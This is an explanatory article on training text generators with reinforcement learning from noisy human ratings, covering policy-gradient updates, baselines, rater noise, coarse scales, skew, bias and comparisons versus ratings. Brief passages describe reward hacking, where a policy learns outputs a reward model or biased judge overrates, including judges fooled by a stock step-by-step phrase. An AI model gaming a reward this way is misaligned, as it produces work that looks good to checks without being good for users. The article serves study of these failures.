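# Training text generators on noisy human ratings of whole outputs

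## Learning from one rating per finished text

A text generator is a program that takes an input, such as a German sentence or a customer's question, and produces a text. Most generators first learn to predict texts that people wrote. Reinforcement learning adds a second stage, in which the generator produces its own text, receives a score for it, and becomes more or less likely to produce that text again. The score can be a single rating from a person who has read the finished text.

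Ratings of finished texts are attractive mostly because they are easy to collect. Someone who reads both languages can rate a translation much faster than they can write one, as Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*. Websites can even get ratings for free. The paper reproduces a Facebook interface in which users give a machine translation one to five stars.

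Researchers call the generator the *policy*, meaning its probability distribution over possible outputs for a given input. The *reward* is the number that training tries to increase. Ideally it would equal the text's *true quality*, the score one wants to optimise, but a person's rating measures that quality imperfectly. A *whole-output rating* covers a finished text without showing which parts earned it. *Partial-output feedback* applies to a word, a span, a step, or an unfinished beginning.

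### One round

Suppose the input is the Facebook example, "Heftiges Gewitter über der Hauptstadt" ("Heavy thunderstorm over the capital"). The policy samples one translation, say "Heavy thunderstorm over the main city", which clumsily translates *Hauptstadt* word for word. A person scores it 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The training program then adjusts the policy and moves on to the next sentence.

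The system receives neither the correct translation nor scores for alternative translations. This is called *bandit feedback*. In *Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback for Interactive NLP*, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues trace the name to a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), who pulls one arm per round without knowing which machine pays best.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 20-word translation has 50,000²⁰ possible forms, or about 10⁹⁴, and the person rates one of them. Most of the rest are gibberish, so an untrained policy would almost never produce a sentence that deserved a good rating. Researchers therefore pre-train the policy on ordinary translation pairs and use ratings only to improve it. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) explain in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* that a policy with a sharply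 peaked distribution keeps showing people the same few outputs, while one with a nearly flat distribution shows them random ones. Learning needs a distribution between these extremes, which pre-training provides.

In most early experiments, the ratings came from a formula instead of people. The formula was usually BLEU, which scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a reference translation written by a person. The learner received only the score, not the reference. BLEU takes the fraction of the output's single words that occur in the reference, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and combines the four fractions by a geometric mean, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. The thunderstorm translation shares four of its six words with the reference, three of its five pairs, two of its four triples and one of its three quadruples, which gives 0.51,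 or 51 on the usual hundred-point scale. "Severe storm above the capital" is a good translation but scores zero, because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. This happens often with single sentences, so Nguyen and colleagues smooth the counts when they use BLEU to simulate a rater. They also report BLEU over a whole test set, which tracks human judgment better.

### The update

A policy generates text word by word, so the probability of a whole output is a product of word probabilities:

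$$P_\theta(\hat y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P_\theta(\hat y_t \mid \hat y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\hat y$ the sampled output of $m$ words, $\hat y_{<t}$ the words before position $t$, and $\theta$ the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training tries to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, the average of $R(\hat y, x)$ over inputs and over the outputs that the policy samples. The direction in which to move $\theta$ is the *policy gradient*:

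$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(R(\hat y, x) - b)\;\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\hat y \mid x)\,\big]$$

$R$ is the reward, which in the simplest case is the rating itself. $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\hat y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes the sampled output more probable. The *baseline* $b$ is an expected reward, such as the average of past ratings. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and samples, which in practice is estimated from one sample.

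The formula uses the identity $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$ to rewrite the derivative of an average over 10⁹⁴ outputs in a form that a single sample can estimate without bias. The rating itself is never differentiated, so training requires only the number the person gave and no account of how they arrived at it.

The thunderstorm translation has a rating of 0.7. With a baseline of 0.5, it did 0.2 better than expected, so every word in it becomes more probable. As a simplified example, suppose only "main" (probability 0.30), "capital" (0.50) and "city" (0.20) can follow "Heavy thunderstorm over the", and the policy sampled "main". The network gives each word a raw score, and a function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The gradient of the log-probability of "main" is $1 - 0.30 = 0.70$ with respect to its own raw score. With respect to each other word's raw score, it is minus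 that word's probability. Multiplying these gradients by 0.2, with a step size of 1 to keep the numbers visible, changes the raw scores by +0.14, −0.10 and −0.04. The new probabilities are about 0.35, 0.46 and 0.19.

The update has made the one bad word more likely, because the single score applies equally to that word and the four good words before it. Other rounds correct this when the policy happens to sample "capital" and the rating is higher.

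Subtracting a baseline from the rating reduces the scatter of individual updates around their expected value. Suppose the person had given the translation 0.3. Without a baseline, the multiplier is +0.3 and the probability of "main" rises from 0.30 to 0.37, although the rating was poor. With a baseline of 0.5, the multiplier is −0.2 and the probability falls to about 0.26. Over very many rounds, both versions move the probabilities in the same direction, because better outputs get bigger pushes and the probabilities must sum to one. That constraint also makes the average of $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta$ over the policy's own samples zero, so subtracting $b$ leaves the expected update unchanged. In simulations by Kreutzer and colleagues, who moved a French-to-English system from parliamentary debates to news commentary and TED talks, subtracting the running average of past scores added about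 one BLEU point on both.

A running average is the same for every sentence, hard or easy. A *critic* is a more specific baseline. It is a second network that predicts the reward the finished text will get, based on the input and the words written so far. Training minimizes the squared difference between its prediction and the eventual rating. Each word then has its own multiplier, $R(\hat y) - V(\hat y_{<t})$, where $V$ is the critic's prediction just before that word. If a good critic predicts 0.8 after "Heavy thunderstorm over the", a final rating of 0.7 gives "main" a multiplier of −0.1, and the mistake now loses probability. However, the critic learns from the same single scores, and its predictions can be poor early in training. Nguyen and colleagues, whose NED-A2C algorithm combines such a critic with a standard translation network, pre-train the critic before bandit learning begins.

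### From ratings to rewards

The direct method uses each rating as $R$ in the formula. It is simple, but few groups of people could supply ratings as fast as it uses them. In the 2017 simulations, the best run on news commentary used roughly 755,000 scored translations. Updating a live system directly from its users' ratings is also risky. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, warn that some user feedback is adversarial or unrepresentative and can make the policy worse. Operators therefore tend to log the ratings and train later, but the log covers only outputs shown under the old policy. Weighting each rating by the ratio of the output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one can correct for this. However, standard corrections of this kind depend on exploration,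 and a product that always displays its most probable output does not explore.

The other route uses a *reward model*, a separate network that learns from a limited number of human judgments to predict the score of any new output. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey of human feedback for text generation by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, gives the simplest way to train one on numerical ratings, which is to minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. The policy can then train on any number of predicted ratings, but it may learn to produce texts that the reward model rates more highly than people would. The usual remedy is a penalty, $\beta \log \big(P_\theta(y \mid x) / P_{\text{SL}}(y \mid x)\big)$, that grows as the policy drifts from $P_{\text{SL}}$, the version it started from; $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

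It is not obvious which route copes better with bad ratings. A model fitted to many ratings at once can average out disagreement between raters. But it also learns any error the raters share as if it were quality, and that error then affects every prediction used to train the policy. Kreutzer and colleagues noted in 2020 that no one had yet measured how much noise such a model removes or how much bias it introduces.

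Instead of scoring outputs, people can also compare two outputs for the same input and say which is better. A reward model can learn from these choices by treating the probability that A beats B as $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are its predicted scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, A should win about 73% of the time. Because raters report only which output is better, a harsh rater and a generous one who agree on the order supply identical data. However, a comparison doesn't show whether both outputs are good or both are terrible, and when two texts differ by only a few words, the choice may be nearly random.

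Early simulations favored learning from comparisons over learning from scores, but comparisons led to smaller gains in neural translation. Using older, linear models to sort news articles by topic, Sokolov and colleagues found that learning from pairs reached its best point two to four times faster than the score-based methods. Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016) also got their best results from pairs in *Stochastic Structured Prediction Under Bandit Feedback*. In neural translation, the pairwise runs of Kreutzer and colleagues needed one to two orders of magnitude fewer iterations but stopped at a lower level. They gained at most 1.79 BLEU points on news commentary, against 2.89 for scores without a baseline, and made no significant gain on TED talks. A formula produced the pairwise judgments in all of these experiments, so the results don't show whether people compare more reliably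 than they score.

### Four imperfections

If the true quality of "Heavy thunderstorm over the main city" is 0.7, its rating can differ from that value in several ways. Nguyen and colleagues wrote formulas for three of them.

*Granularity* is the number of distinct values the scale allows. Their formula rounds a score $s$ to the nearest of $g+1$ evenly spaced levels, $\text{round}(gs)/g$. With $g = 5$, the thunderstorm translation gets 0.8, and so does a better one whose quality is 0.85, so the ratings no longer show the difference between them. With thumbs up or down ($g = 1$), the thunderstorm translation gets 1.

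*Rater variance* is the random spread of individual ratings around their average for the same output. It includes people's disagreement with each other (low *inter-rater agreement*) and with their own earlier ratings (low *intra-rater agreement*). To estimate a realistic amount of variance, the researchers used 7,200 sentences that several crowdworkers had each rated on a hundred-point scale. Raters agreed fairly well on very bad and very good translations but varied widely on middling ones. A line fitted to this data gives a standard deviation of about 20 points for an average rating of 70, so one person may well give the thunderstorm translation 0.5 and the next 0.9. The average over many people is still 0.7.

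*Skew* is a uniformly harsh or lenient use of the scale, which changes a score $s$ to $s^\rho$. If a translation's score is 0.7, a harsh rater with $\rho = 2$ gives it 0.49 and a lenient rater with $\rho = 0.5$ gives it 0.84. Both raters still put every pair of translations in the right order.

*Systematic bias* is error tied to some feature of the text. A rater who prefers longer texts might give the thunderstorm translation 0.8 because it has one more word than it needs, and then give "A heavy thunderstorm is now over the main city" 0.9, even though it still contains the mistake. Adding raters does not help if they all share the same bias. Fernandes and colleagues cite evidence that untrained crowdworkers judge by surface features, and one comparison in which crowdworkers ranked translation systems in a completely different order from professional translators. Nguyen and colleagues' formulas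 do not cover systematic bias because their noise depends only on the score, not on the text's content. They acknowledge that real noise probably depends on the input.

### From translation to assistants

The first work of this kind trained linear models for statistical machine translation. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) trained a component that reorders candidate translations, using only a BLEU-based loss for the one candidate it predicted. They presented this as a simulation of a user who personalises a translation system by scoring its output. Their method performed about as well as methods with richer feedback. The move to neural networks in 2017 made the gains much larger. On news commentary, linear models had improved by at most 0.82 BLEU points, while the neural models of Kreutzer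 and colleagues improved by up to 4.08.

The focus of research then shifted from translation to summarisation and later to instruction-following models, as the survey by Fernandes and colleagues describes. Ziegler and colleagues in 2019 and Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 asked people to rank alternative summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues in 2022 trained models to follow instructions. These projects trained reward models on rankings, whereas the translation work had mostly used scores. This approach became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is how most people have heard of this research.

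By 2026, text generators are trained with automatic checks as well as human judgment. In mathematics and programming, a computer can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, call reinforcement learning on such checks the method of choice for eliciting reasoning in language models. The method requires tasks with a clear right answer, but *RubricHub* (2026) describes how researchers have extended it to open-ended tasks with *rubrics*, lists of explicit criteria for a good response. A second language model usually judges whether the response meets each criterion. In the scheme that Plesner and colleagues use for medical questions, each criterion has a weight, which is negative for faults, and the reward is the sum of the weights that apply divided by the sum of all the positive weights.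 For example, a response that meets a criterion worth 5, misses one worth 3 and commits a fault worth −2 gets 3/8.

The program's score is still one number for a finished text, and the policy gradient uses it exactly as it uses a person's rating of 0.7. The baseline is different, though, because Plesner and colleagues train with GRPO, which samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average. A program can score eight answers to one question as easily as one, but a person using a chatbot or a translation site can't be expected to rate that many.

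People still contribute judgments, but increasingly do so indirectly. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) still describes reward models built on preferences as broadly applicable, while noting that they need preference data and can be opaque. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, language models supplied both the training rewards and the final grades. The human contribution to the grading was a spot check in which two experts reviewed 50 of one model's verdicts and found no errors, though the researchers call this sample small. Kili Technology, which sells data-labelling tools and so has an interest in the matter, reports that the developer DeepSeek replaced single-number reward models with one that writes text for hard-to-check tasks in its V4 models, which reduced the need for large-scale human annotation. *EnGRICH* (2026) learns criteria from a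 limited number of written human critiques and applies those criteria to further examples that have no human critique.

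## What theory predicts for each kind of rating error

One rated text produces the update $(R - b)\,d(\hat y)$, where $d(\hat y)$ is the direction $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\hat y \mid x)$. Because $d$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples, adding a constant to every rating, like subtracting a baseline, doesn't change the average update. Multiplying every rating by the same positive number only changes the step size. Raters can therefore shift or stretch the whole scale evenly without doing harm, but most real errors are less uniform.

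### Random noise

Suppose a rating is the true quality plus noise, $R = s(\hat y) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ averages to zero for every output and has standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s(\hat y) - b)\,d(\hat y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\, d(\hat y)\big]$$

The second term is zero because the noise averages out for each output separately. The policy therefore moves in the right direction on average, however noisy the raters are. But the noise increases the variance of individual updates by $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|d(\hat y)\|^2$, the noise variance times the average squared length of $d$.

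In the thunderstorm translation, the noise is as large as the signal. Real raters' scores for a text of quality 0.7 have a standard deviation of about 0.2. For the choice of the word "main", $d$ has the components 0.70, −0.50 and −0.20, so its squared length is 0.78 and the noise adds 0.04 × 0.78, or about 0.031. The noiseless update, with its multiplier of 0.2, has about the same squared length. If the noise follows a bell curve, about one rater in six scores the translation below the baseline of 0.5, and the update then makes the text less likely when it should make it more likely.

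Scatter slows training. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) describes gradient variance as a penalty on the speed of optimisation, and a standard bound makes the penalty explicit. If $g$ is the noisy update, $\alpha$ the step size and $L$ a limit on the curvature of the expected reward $J$, one step improves $J$ on average by at least

$$\alpha\,\|\nabla J\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2} L \alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2$$

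With the best $\alpha$, this equals $\|\nabla J\|^4 / (2L\,\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2)$. Doubling the average squared length of the update, as the noise does in the thunderstorm example, therefore halves the guaranteed progress per step.

A baseline does not help against this noise. According to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged if, for a given input, it is independent of the sampled output. Such a baseline can account for a sentence being hard, but not for this rater being 0.2 too generous about this translation. A baseline computed from other noisy ratings also adds noise of its own. If each of eight outputs has the average rating of the other seven as its baseline, the noise variance of the update is 8/7 of what a fixed baseline would give. (Using the average of all eight instead, as some variants of GRPO do, only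 shrinks the whole update by the factor 7/8.) The exception is noise that several ratings share. If a rater in a bad mood takes 0.1 off everything, a baseline made from the same rater's other ratings also drops by 0.1, so the difference between the rating and the baseline stays the same.

Averaging four independent ratings of the same text reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 0.2 to 0.1, and the chance of pushing the thunderstorm translation the wrong way from 16% to about 2%. But the same four ratings could instead cover four texts. Let $V_s$ be the variance from sampling outputs and $V_n$ the variance from the raters. With $n$ ratings in total and $k$ for each text, the variance of the averaged update is $(k V_s + V_n)/n$. This is smallest at $k = 1$, so someone who trains directly on ratings and can easily generate more texts does better to have new texts rated than to have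 old ones rated again.

Training a model to predict the reward is another way to average out noise. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that replacing a noisy reward with the mean of $N$ rewards for the same situation divides the variance by $N$. They then trained a network to predict rewards for simulated walking robots, where no situation recurs exactly. The predictor improved results over the better of two standard methods by an average of 29% when the added noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and by 176% at 0.4. Without noise, it made results about 8% worse because a predictor has errors of its own. A reward model for text likewise reduces the noise in ratings but adds its own errors.

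### Flipped yes/no ratings

With thumbs up or down, noise takes the form of flips. Let $f_0$ be the chance that a bad output gets a thumbs up and $f_1$ the chance that a good one gets a thumbs down. Good outputs then have an average rating of $1 - f_1$ and bad ones an average of $f_0$. With $s = 1$ for good and $s = 0$ for bad,

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s] = (1 - f_0 - f_1)\,s + f_0$$

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, prove this result for automatic checkers, and the same algebra applies to human raters. If $f_0$ is the share of bad outputs rated good and $f_1$ the share of good outputs rated bad, the constant $f_0$ in the average rating drops out of the expected update, leaving the clean update multiplied by $c = 1 - f_0 - f_1$. If 20% of ratings flip each way, good outputs average 0.8 and bad ones 0.2, so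 $c$ is 0.6. If polite users approve of 90% of good answers and 70% of bad ones, $c$ is only 0.2. At $c = 0$ the ratings carry no information, and below zero training makes the outputs worse. Anyone who knows the flip rates can undo the shrinkage by subtracting $f_0$ from each rating and dividing by $c$. Both Cai and colleagues and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) build on this idea.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow a whole training run instead of a single step. They sort a model's answers to a prompt into good and bad, and derive how the share $p$ of bad answers changes under GRPO. Their version of GRPO also divides each rating's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. The result is

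$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{c}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the observed ratings. If $c$ is positive, the bad answers eventually die out whatever the exact flip rates. If it is negative, they take over. Flips with a positive $c$ thus change the rate of learning but not its fate, and Rad and colleagues estimate that training at $c = 0.5$ needs roughly twice as many steps.

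This estimate fits the middle of training, when about half the answers are bad. Solving the equation for later stages gives a much larger slowdown. With 20% flips each way, going from 50% bad answers to 1% takes almost four times as many steps as with clean ratings, and going to 0.1% takes about eleven times as many. The slowdown grows because the training signal is divided by $\sigma(p)$, the spread of the ratings. When nearly all answers are good, clean ratings barely vary, so dividing by their small spread amplifies the remaining signal. Flips keep the spread wide, so the signal is amplified less.

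The equation also leaves out the randomness of small samples. When half the answers are good, flips at $c = 0.6$ shrink the signal but leave the scatter unchanged, so the progress guaranteed by the per-step bound falls to $0.6^2 = 0.36$ of its clean value. Training would then need about 2.8 times as many ratings, rather than 1.7 times.

### Coarse scales

Unlike noise, rounding gives the same text the same error every time. On a scale with six values, true scores of 0.32 and 0.45 both become 0.4. On a two-value scale, both become 0. A policy trained on these ratings gets no extra reward for the better text, and asking the same careful rater again does not help. Rounding also exaggerates some differences, since 0.49 and 0.51 become 0 and 1 on the two-value scale. If all eight outputs in a GRPO group get a thumbs down, every rating equals the group average and the update is zero.

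Noisy raters can restore some of the information lost to rounding, provided the noise comes before the rounding. Suppose a rater's impression of a text is its true score plus bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the rater gives a thumbs up whenever the impression is above 0.5. The text worth 0.32 then gets a thumbs up 18% of the time and the text worth 0.45 gets one 40% of the time, so their average ratings now differ and are in the right order. On the six-value scale, the same noise brings the averages to about 0.32 and 0.45, almost exactly the true scores. Engineers use the same technique, called dithering, when they add noise to audio and images before rounding.

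On the two-value scale, the two texts are hard to tell apart when there is too little noise or too much. With a standard deviation of 0.02, each text gets a thumbs up less than once in a hundred ratings. With a standard deviation of 1, the rates are 43% and 48%, and it takes a very large number of ratings to detect the difference. Some disagreement between raters about where "good" begins has the same effect as moderate noise. So a coarse scale and noisy raters do less damage together than their separate effects would suggest, but only if the learner has enough ratings to average over.

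On the two-value scale, noise and rounding together stretch some gaps between restored scores and shrink others, as harsh and lenient raters also do. A true gap of 0.13 has become 0.22, but the same gap between two very good texts would almost vanish.

### Harsh and lenient raters

A rater with skew $\rho$, who reports $s^\rho$ instead of $s$, still ranks any two texts correctly. But the policy gradient raises the *average* rating, and averaging skewed ratings can rank two policies incorrectly. Suppose a rater reports the fourth power, the harshest skew that Nguyen and colleagues simulate. One translation system always produces translations worth 0.5, while another produces translations worth 0.8 or 0.1 equally often. The first system has the higher true average (0.5 versus 0.45), but the second gets the higher average rating (about 0.20 versus 0.06).

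| Policy | True scores | True average | Harsh ratings | Average harsh rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0.06 |
| Erratic | 0.8 or 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.4096 or 0.0001 | 0.20 |

The steady system is better, but the erratic one's average rating is more than three times as high. Lenient raters favour steady systems instead. With $\rho = 0.25$, a system that always scores 0.5 gets an average rating of 0.84. One that scores 0.9 or 0.2 equally often gets 0.82, although its true average is higher, at 0.55.

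Skew in the ratings can change which policy is optimal only if improving the translations of some sentences makes others worse. If the policy could choose a translation for each sentence independently, the optimum would stay the same, because the best translation of every sentence still has the highest rating. But a network uses the same parameters for all sentences, so such trade-offs are common, and training on a harsh rater's scores resolves them in favour of the sentences that the system already translates well.

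Skew also changes the size of the signal. Near a score $s$, it multiplies small differences in quality by $\rho s^{\rho - 1}$. For the fourth-power rater, this factor is about 2 at a score of 0.8 and 0.1 at a score of 0.3. Scores of 0.2 and 0.3 become 0.0016 and 0.0081, a difference almost too small to learn from. A harsh rater is therefore most damaging for a weak system, whose outputs nearly all lie at the bottom of the scale, and a lenient rater shrinks the differences between good outputs.

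### Bias tied to a feature of the text

Now let the rating contain an error $B(\hat y)$ that depends on the text itself. The expected update gains the extra term

$$\mathbb{E}\big[B(\hat y)\,d(\hat y)\big]$$

Because $d$ averages to zero, this term is the covariance between the bias and the direction of the update. It vanishes if the bias is the same for every output the policy can produce. For example, a preference for long texts has no effect if all outputs have the same length. If the bias differs between outputs, the term pushes the policy towards those that raters overrate, and collecting more ratings does not weaken this push.

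Suppose the true quality of a summary is highest at 20 words and equals $0.8 - 0.002\,(\ell - 20)^2$ for a length of $\ell$ words. Raters add 0.012 for every word beyond 20 and subtract 0.012 for every word short of it. The average rating then peaks at 23 words, where quality is 0.782. If quality falls off as $a(\ell - 20)^2$ and the bias is $b$ per word, the peak moves by $b/(2a)$ words and the policy loses $b^2/(4a)$ in quality. Doubling the bias therefore doubles the shift and quadruples the loss. The loss is also greatest when $a$ is small, so a slight bias does the most damage where quality hardly depends on length. The policy can then move far from 20 words before the drop in quality from another word outweighs the bias. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy reduces this shift but also holds back real improvements.

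Yes/no ratings can have the same problem, because the chance that a rating is flipped may depend on the text. Cai and colleagues report that earlier tests of language models as judges found false-positive rates from 35% to 66.8% for wrong answers that began with a stock phrase announcing a step-by-step solution. A single pair of flip rates cannot describe such a judge. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that in that case their corrections fix only the average error and leave a covariance term.

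### Errors on particular outputs

These derivations treat an error as a rule that applies to all texts. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study errors in the reward for a single output and find that their effect depends on how likely the policy was to produce that output. They compare true quality with a *proxy reward*, the imperfect number that training uses, and classify errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by how they change the rate at which true quality rises.

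Their policy is a softmax over a fixed list of outputs. Each output has a feature vector, and its raw score is the product of that vector with the parameters. If the feature vectors are at right angles to each other and have length 1, the raw score $z$ of an output $y$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz(y)}{dt} = P_\theta(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $r(y)$ is its proxy reward and $\bar r$ is the policy's current average. An output's raw score therefore rises only if its reward is above average, and the rise is proportional to the probability it already has.

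Theory predicts that two kinds of rating error are benign. The first is an error that leaves a poor output's reward below the policy's average proxy reward. If the average is 0.5 and the output gets 0.3 instead of 0.1, the error hardly matters, because the output loses probability either way. (A wrongly low reward for the best output is an exception.) The second is an error on a very improbable output, which does little harm even if the reward is far too high, because the output's probability scales its effect on the policy. Shang and colleagues prove that training with such an error produces nearly the same policy as training without it, but their proof requires the output's initial probability to be extremely small, with a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. With features of length 1, a reward error of 1 and one unit of training time, the probability has to be below about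 one in a million for the proof to keep the two policies within 1% of each other.

The familiar harmful error is giving a bad output a higher proxy reward than the best output. Training can then end with the policy producing the bad output, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Shang and colleagues show a less familiar problem, which is that an output of middling quality can trap the policy even when all the rewards are accurate.

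In their demonstration, the best output is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Suppose the policy gives the best output a probability of 0.01 and the mediocre one 0.59, and spreads the remaining 0.40 over the bad ones. The average reward is then 0.08, so the best output is 0.92 above average and the mediocre one 0.72. Multiplying these advantages by the outputs' probabilities gives the rates at which their raw scores grow, 0.009 and 0.42. The mediocre output's score therefore grows about 46 times as fast. Since the probabilities have to add up to one, the best output becomes less likely, despite having the highest reward. Once the policy produces the mediocre output almost every time, progress almost stops, because the average is nearly 0.8, the mediocre output's advantage is nearly zero, and the best output is too rare to gain quickly.

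If the mediocre output instead gets a false reward of −1, it loses probability from the start and the best output gains, so a large error speeds up learning. In the simulations, the difference in training time grew as the initial probability of the best output fell, and runs with sampled updates showed similar trends. The main theorem is that the difference can be arbitrarily long. If $q$ is the initial probability of the best output, escaping the trap takes at least on the order of $q^{-14/13}$, while training with the false reward takes at most on the order of $q^{-1}$. The guaranteed ratio between these times grows only as the thirteenth root of $1/q$, so making the best output ten trillion times rarer raises it only tenfold, though the real ratio may be larger.

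The same mechanism makes a second kind of rating error harmful. If a *bad* output is more probable than the best one and wrongly gets a moderate reward, the policy can stall on it, even if that reward is too low to cause reward hacking.

The theory suggests that lenient and harsh human raters are not equally harmful. A lenient rater with $\rho = 0.25$ raises a middling text's score from 0.5 to 0.84 while a perfect text stays at 1, which makes the policy more likely to get stuck on middling texts. A harsh rater lowers the scores of middling texts much more than those of excellent ones, which might help the policy move past them. A two-value scale can have the same effect by turning 0.45 into 0. This only works if the policy sometimes produces excellent texts, because harsh ratings remove the only signal available to a policy whose best output is middling.

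Whether rewarding a mediocre output helps or hurts can depend on how similar it is to the best one. If their features point in opposing directions, raising the probability of the mediocre output lowers that of the best one, and the policy may never reach the best one. If their features are similar, raising the probability of the mediocre output also helps the best one. When they are extremely similar, rewarding the mediocre output may even be necessary. For example, "Heavy thunderstorm over the main city" and "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital" share most of their words, so rewarding the first probably makes the second more likely too. Such overlaps are common in text, so it is hard to say how often translation policies get stuck on a mediocre output.

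Shang and colleagues tested one consequence by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each had two added formal constraints, such as a rule that the response must start with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only if both were met. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, it could learn only that one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit worked quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the outcome does not depend only on the model's initial probability of meeting each constraint.

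They also used the theory to judge reward models. The usual test counts how often a reward model ranks a better response above a worse one. Their revised test does not penalize a wrong ranking when all the worse responses get less than the policy's average reward, since those errors should be benign. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the test results with the improvement in quality, which they measured with another reward model treated as the ground truth. The revised test usually predicted the improvement better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so classifying errors this way explains only part of what makes a reward useful.

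The theory makes three simplifications. It uses a linear softmax, whereas a language model also changes its features as it learns. It assumes exact gradients, as if every possible output were rated at every step, so it leaves out rater variance. It considers only one input, so it also leaves out the trade-offs between sentences through which skew causes harm. The experiments with language models relax all three assumptions, but their rewards come from programs and reward models, not from people.

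### Comparisons instead of ratings

If raters' scales are distorted, asking them which of two texts is better might avoid the problem. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) works out when it does. They consider a learner with a fixed log of $n$ ratings or $n$ comparisons, and measure how far the policy it learns falls short of the best one.

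In their model, a rating is some function of the true quality and random noise. The average rating must rise with quality, so that better outputs get higher ratings on average. The noise must be symmetric around that average, and a technical condition rules out very abrupt distortions. Their main example is a harsh rater ($\rho = 2$) whose average rating is the square of the true quality and whose noise grows with quality. For comparisons, they apply the usual logistic model to the *true* qualities.

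With ratings that cover all the outputs, the shortfall under the squaring rater shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/4}$ in the worst case. With comparisons it shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. Ratings are slower because squaring shrinks small differences near zero. Two outputs with true qualities of 0 and $\delta$ get average ratings of 0 and $\delta^2$, so a difference of 0.1 becomes 0.01. The random error in an average of $n$ ratings is proportional to $n^{-1/2}$, so the learner can detect the difference only when $\delta^2$ is larger than that error, which requires a $\delta$ larger than some multiple of $n^{-1/4}$. At these rates, halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many ratings but 4 times as many comparisons.

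The result for ratings is worse when the log covers the best outputs but contains only a few ratings of some others, because one of those others may have a very high average by luck. Learners usually guard against this by subtracting a penalty from outputs with few ratings. Ji and colleagues construct a case with heavy-tailed noise in which a standard penalty, based only on the variance of the ratings, is too small, and the learner's shortfall stays constant as the log grows. Nobody knows the full shape of the noise for human raters, but a learner that did could set the right penalty and converge, though still at the slower rate because of the squaring.

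The advantage of comparisons depends on the assumption that they are unbiased. Ji and colleagues also analyse the opposite case, in which people compare texts by the same distorted impressions they use for rating. For a choice between two outputs, the number of ratings needed to find the better one is then less than $0.25\,\sigma^2$ times the number of comparisons, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the rating noise on a scale from 0 to 1. Fewer ratings than comparisons are therefore needed whenever $\sigma^2$ is at most 4, and real raters are far less noisy than that. If the standard deviation is 0.2, for example, $\sigma^2$ is 0.04 and the number of ratings needed is less than a hundredth of the number of comparisons.

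That number probably makes ratings look too good relative to comparisons, because the comparison model is very noisy on a scale this short. If qualities lie between 0 and 1, the model has people prefer a perfect text to a worthless one only 73% of the time, and most people would surely do better. The theorem supports only the narrower conclusion that comparisons have no built-in advantage over ratings when both carry the same bias. Ji and colleagues think the practical success of learning from preferences suggests that human comparisons really are less biased. This is a reasonable guess, but their theory assumes it and so cannot confirm it.

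When ratings are right on average, the choice between ratings and comparisons depends on how noisy each is. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) analyzes this case, assuming both have bell-shaped noise. As the number of judgments grows, the worst-case errors of the two methods shrink at the same rate, and which method is better doesn't depend on the number of items. Each comparison conveys less information than a rating, so comparisons must be sufficiently less noisy to produce smaller errors. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues found that crowdworkers' comparisons were less noisy than their ratings in a variety of tasks, and typically faster to collect, but produced smaller errors only in tasks where the noise was low enough.

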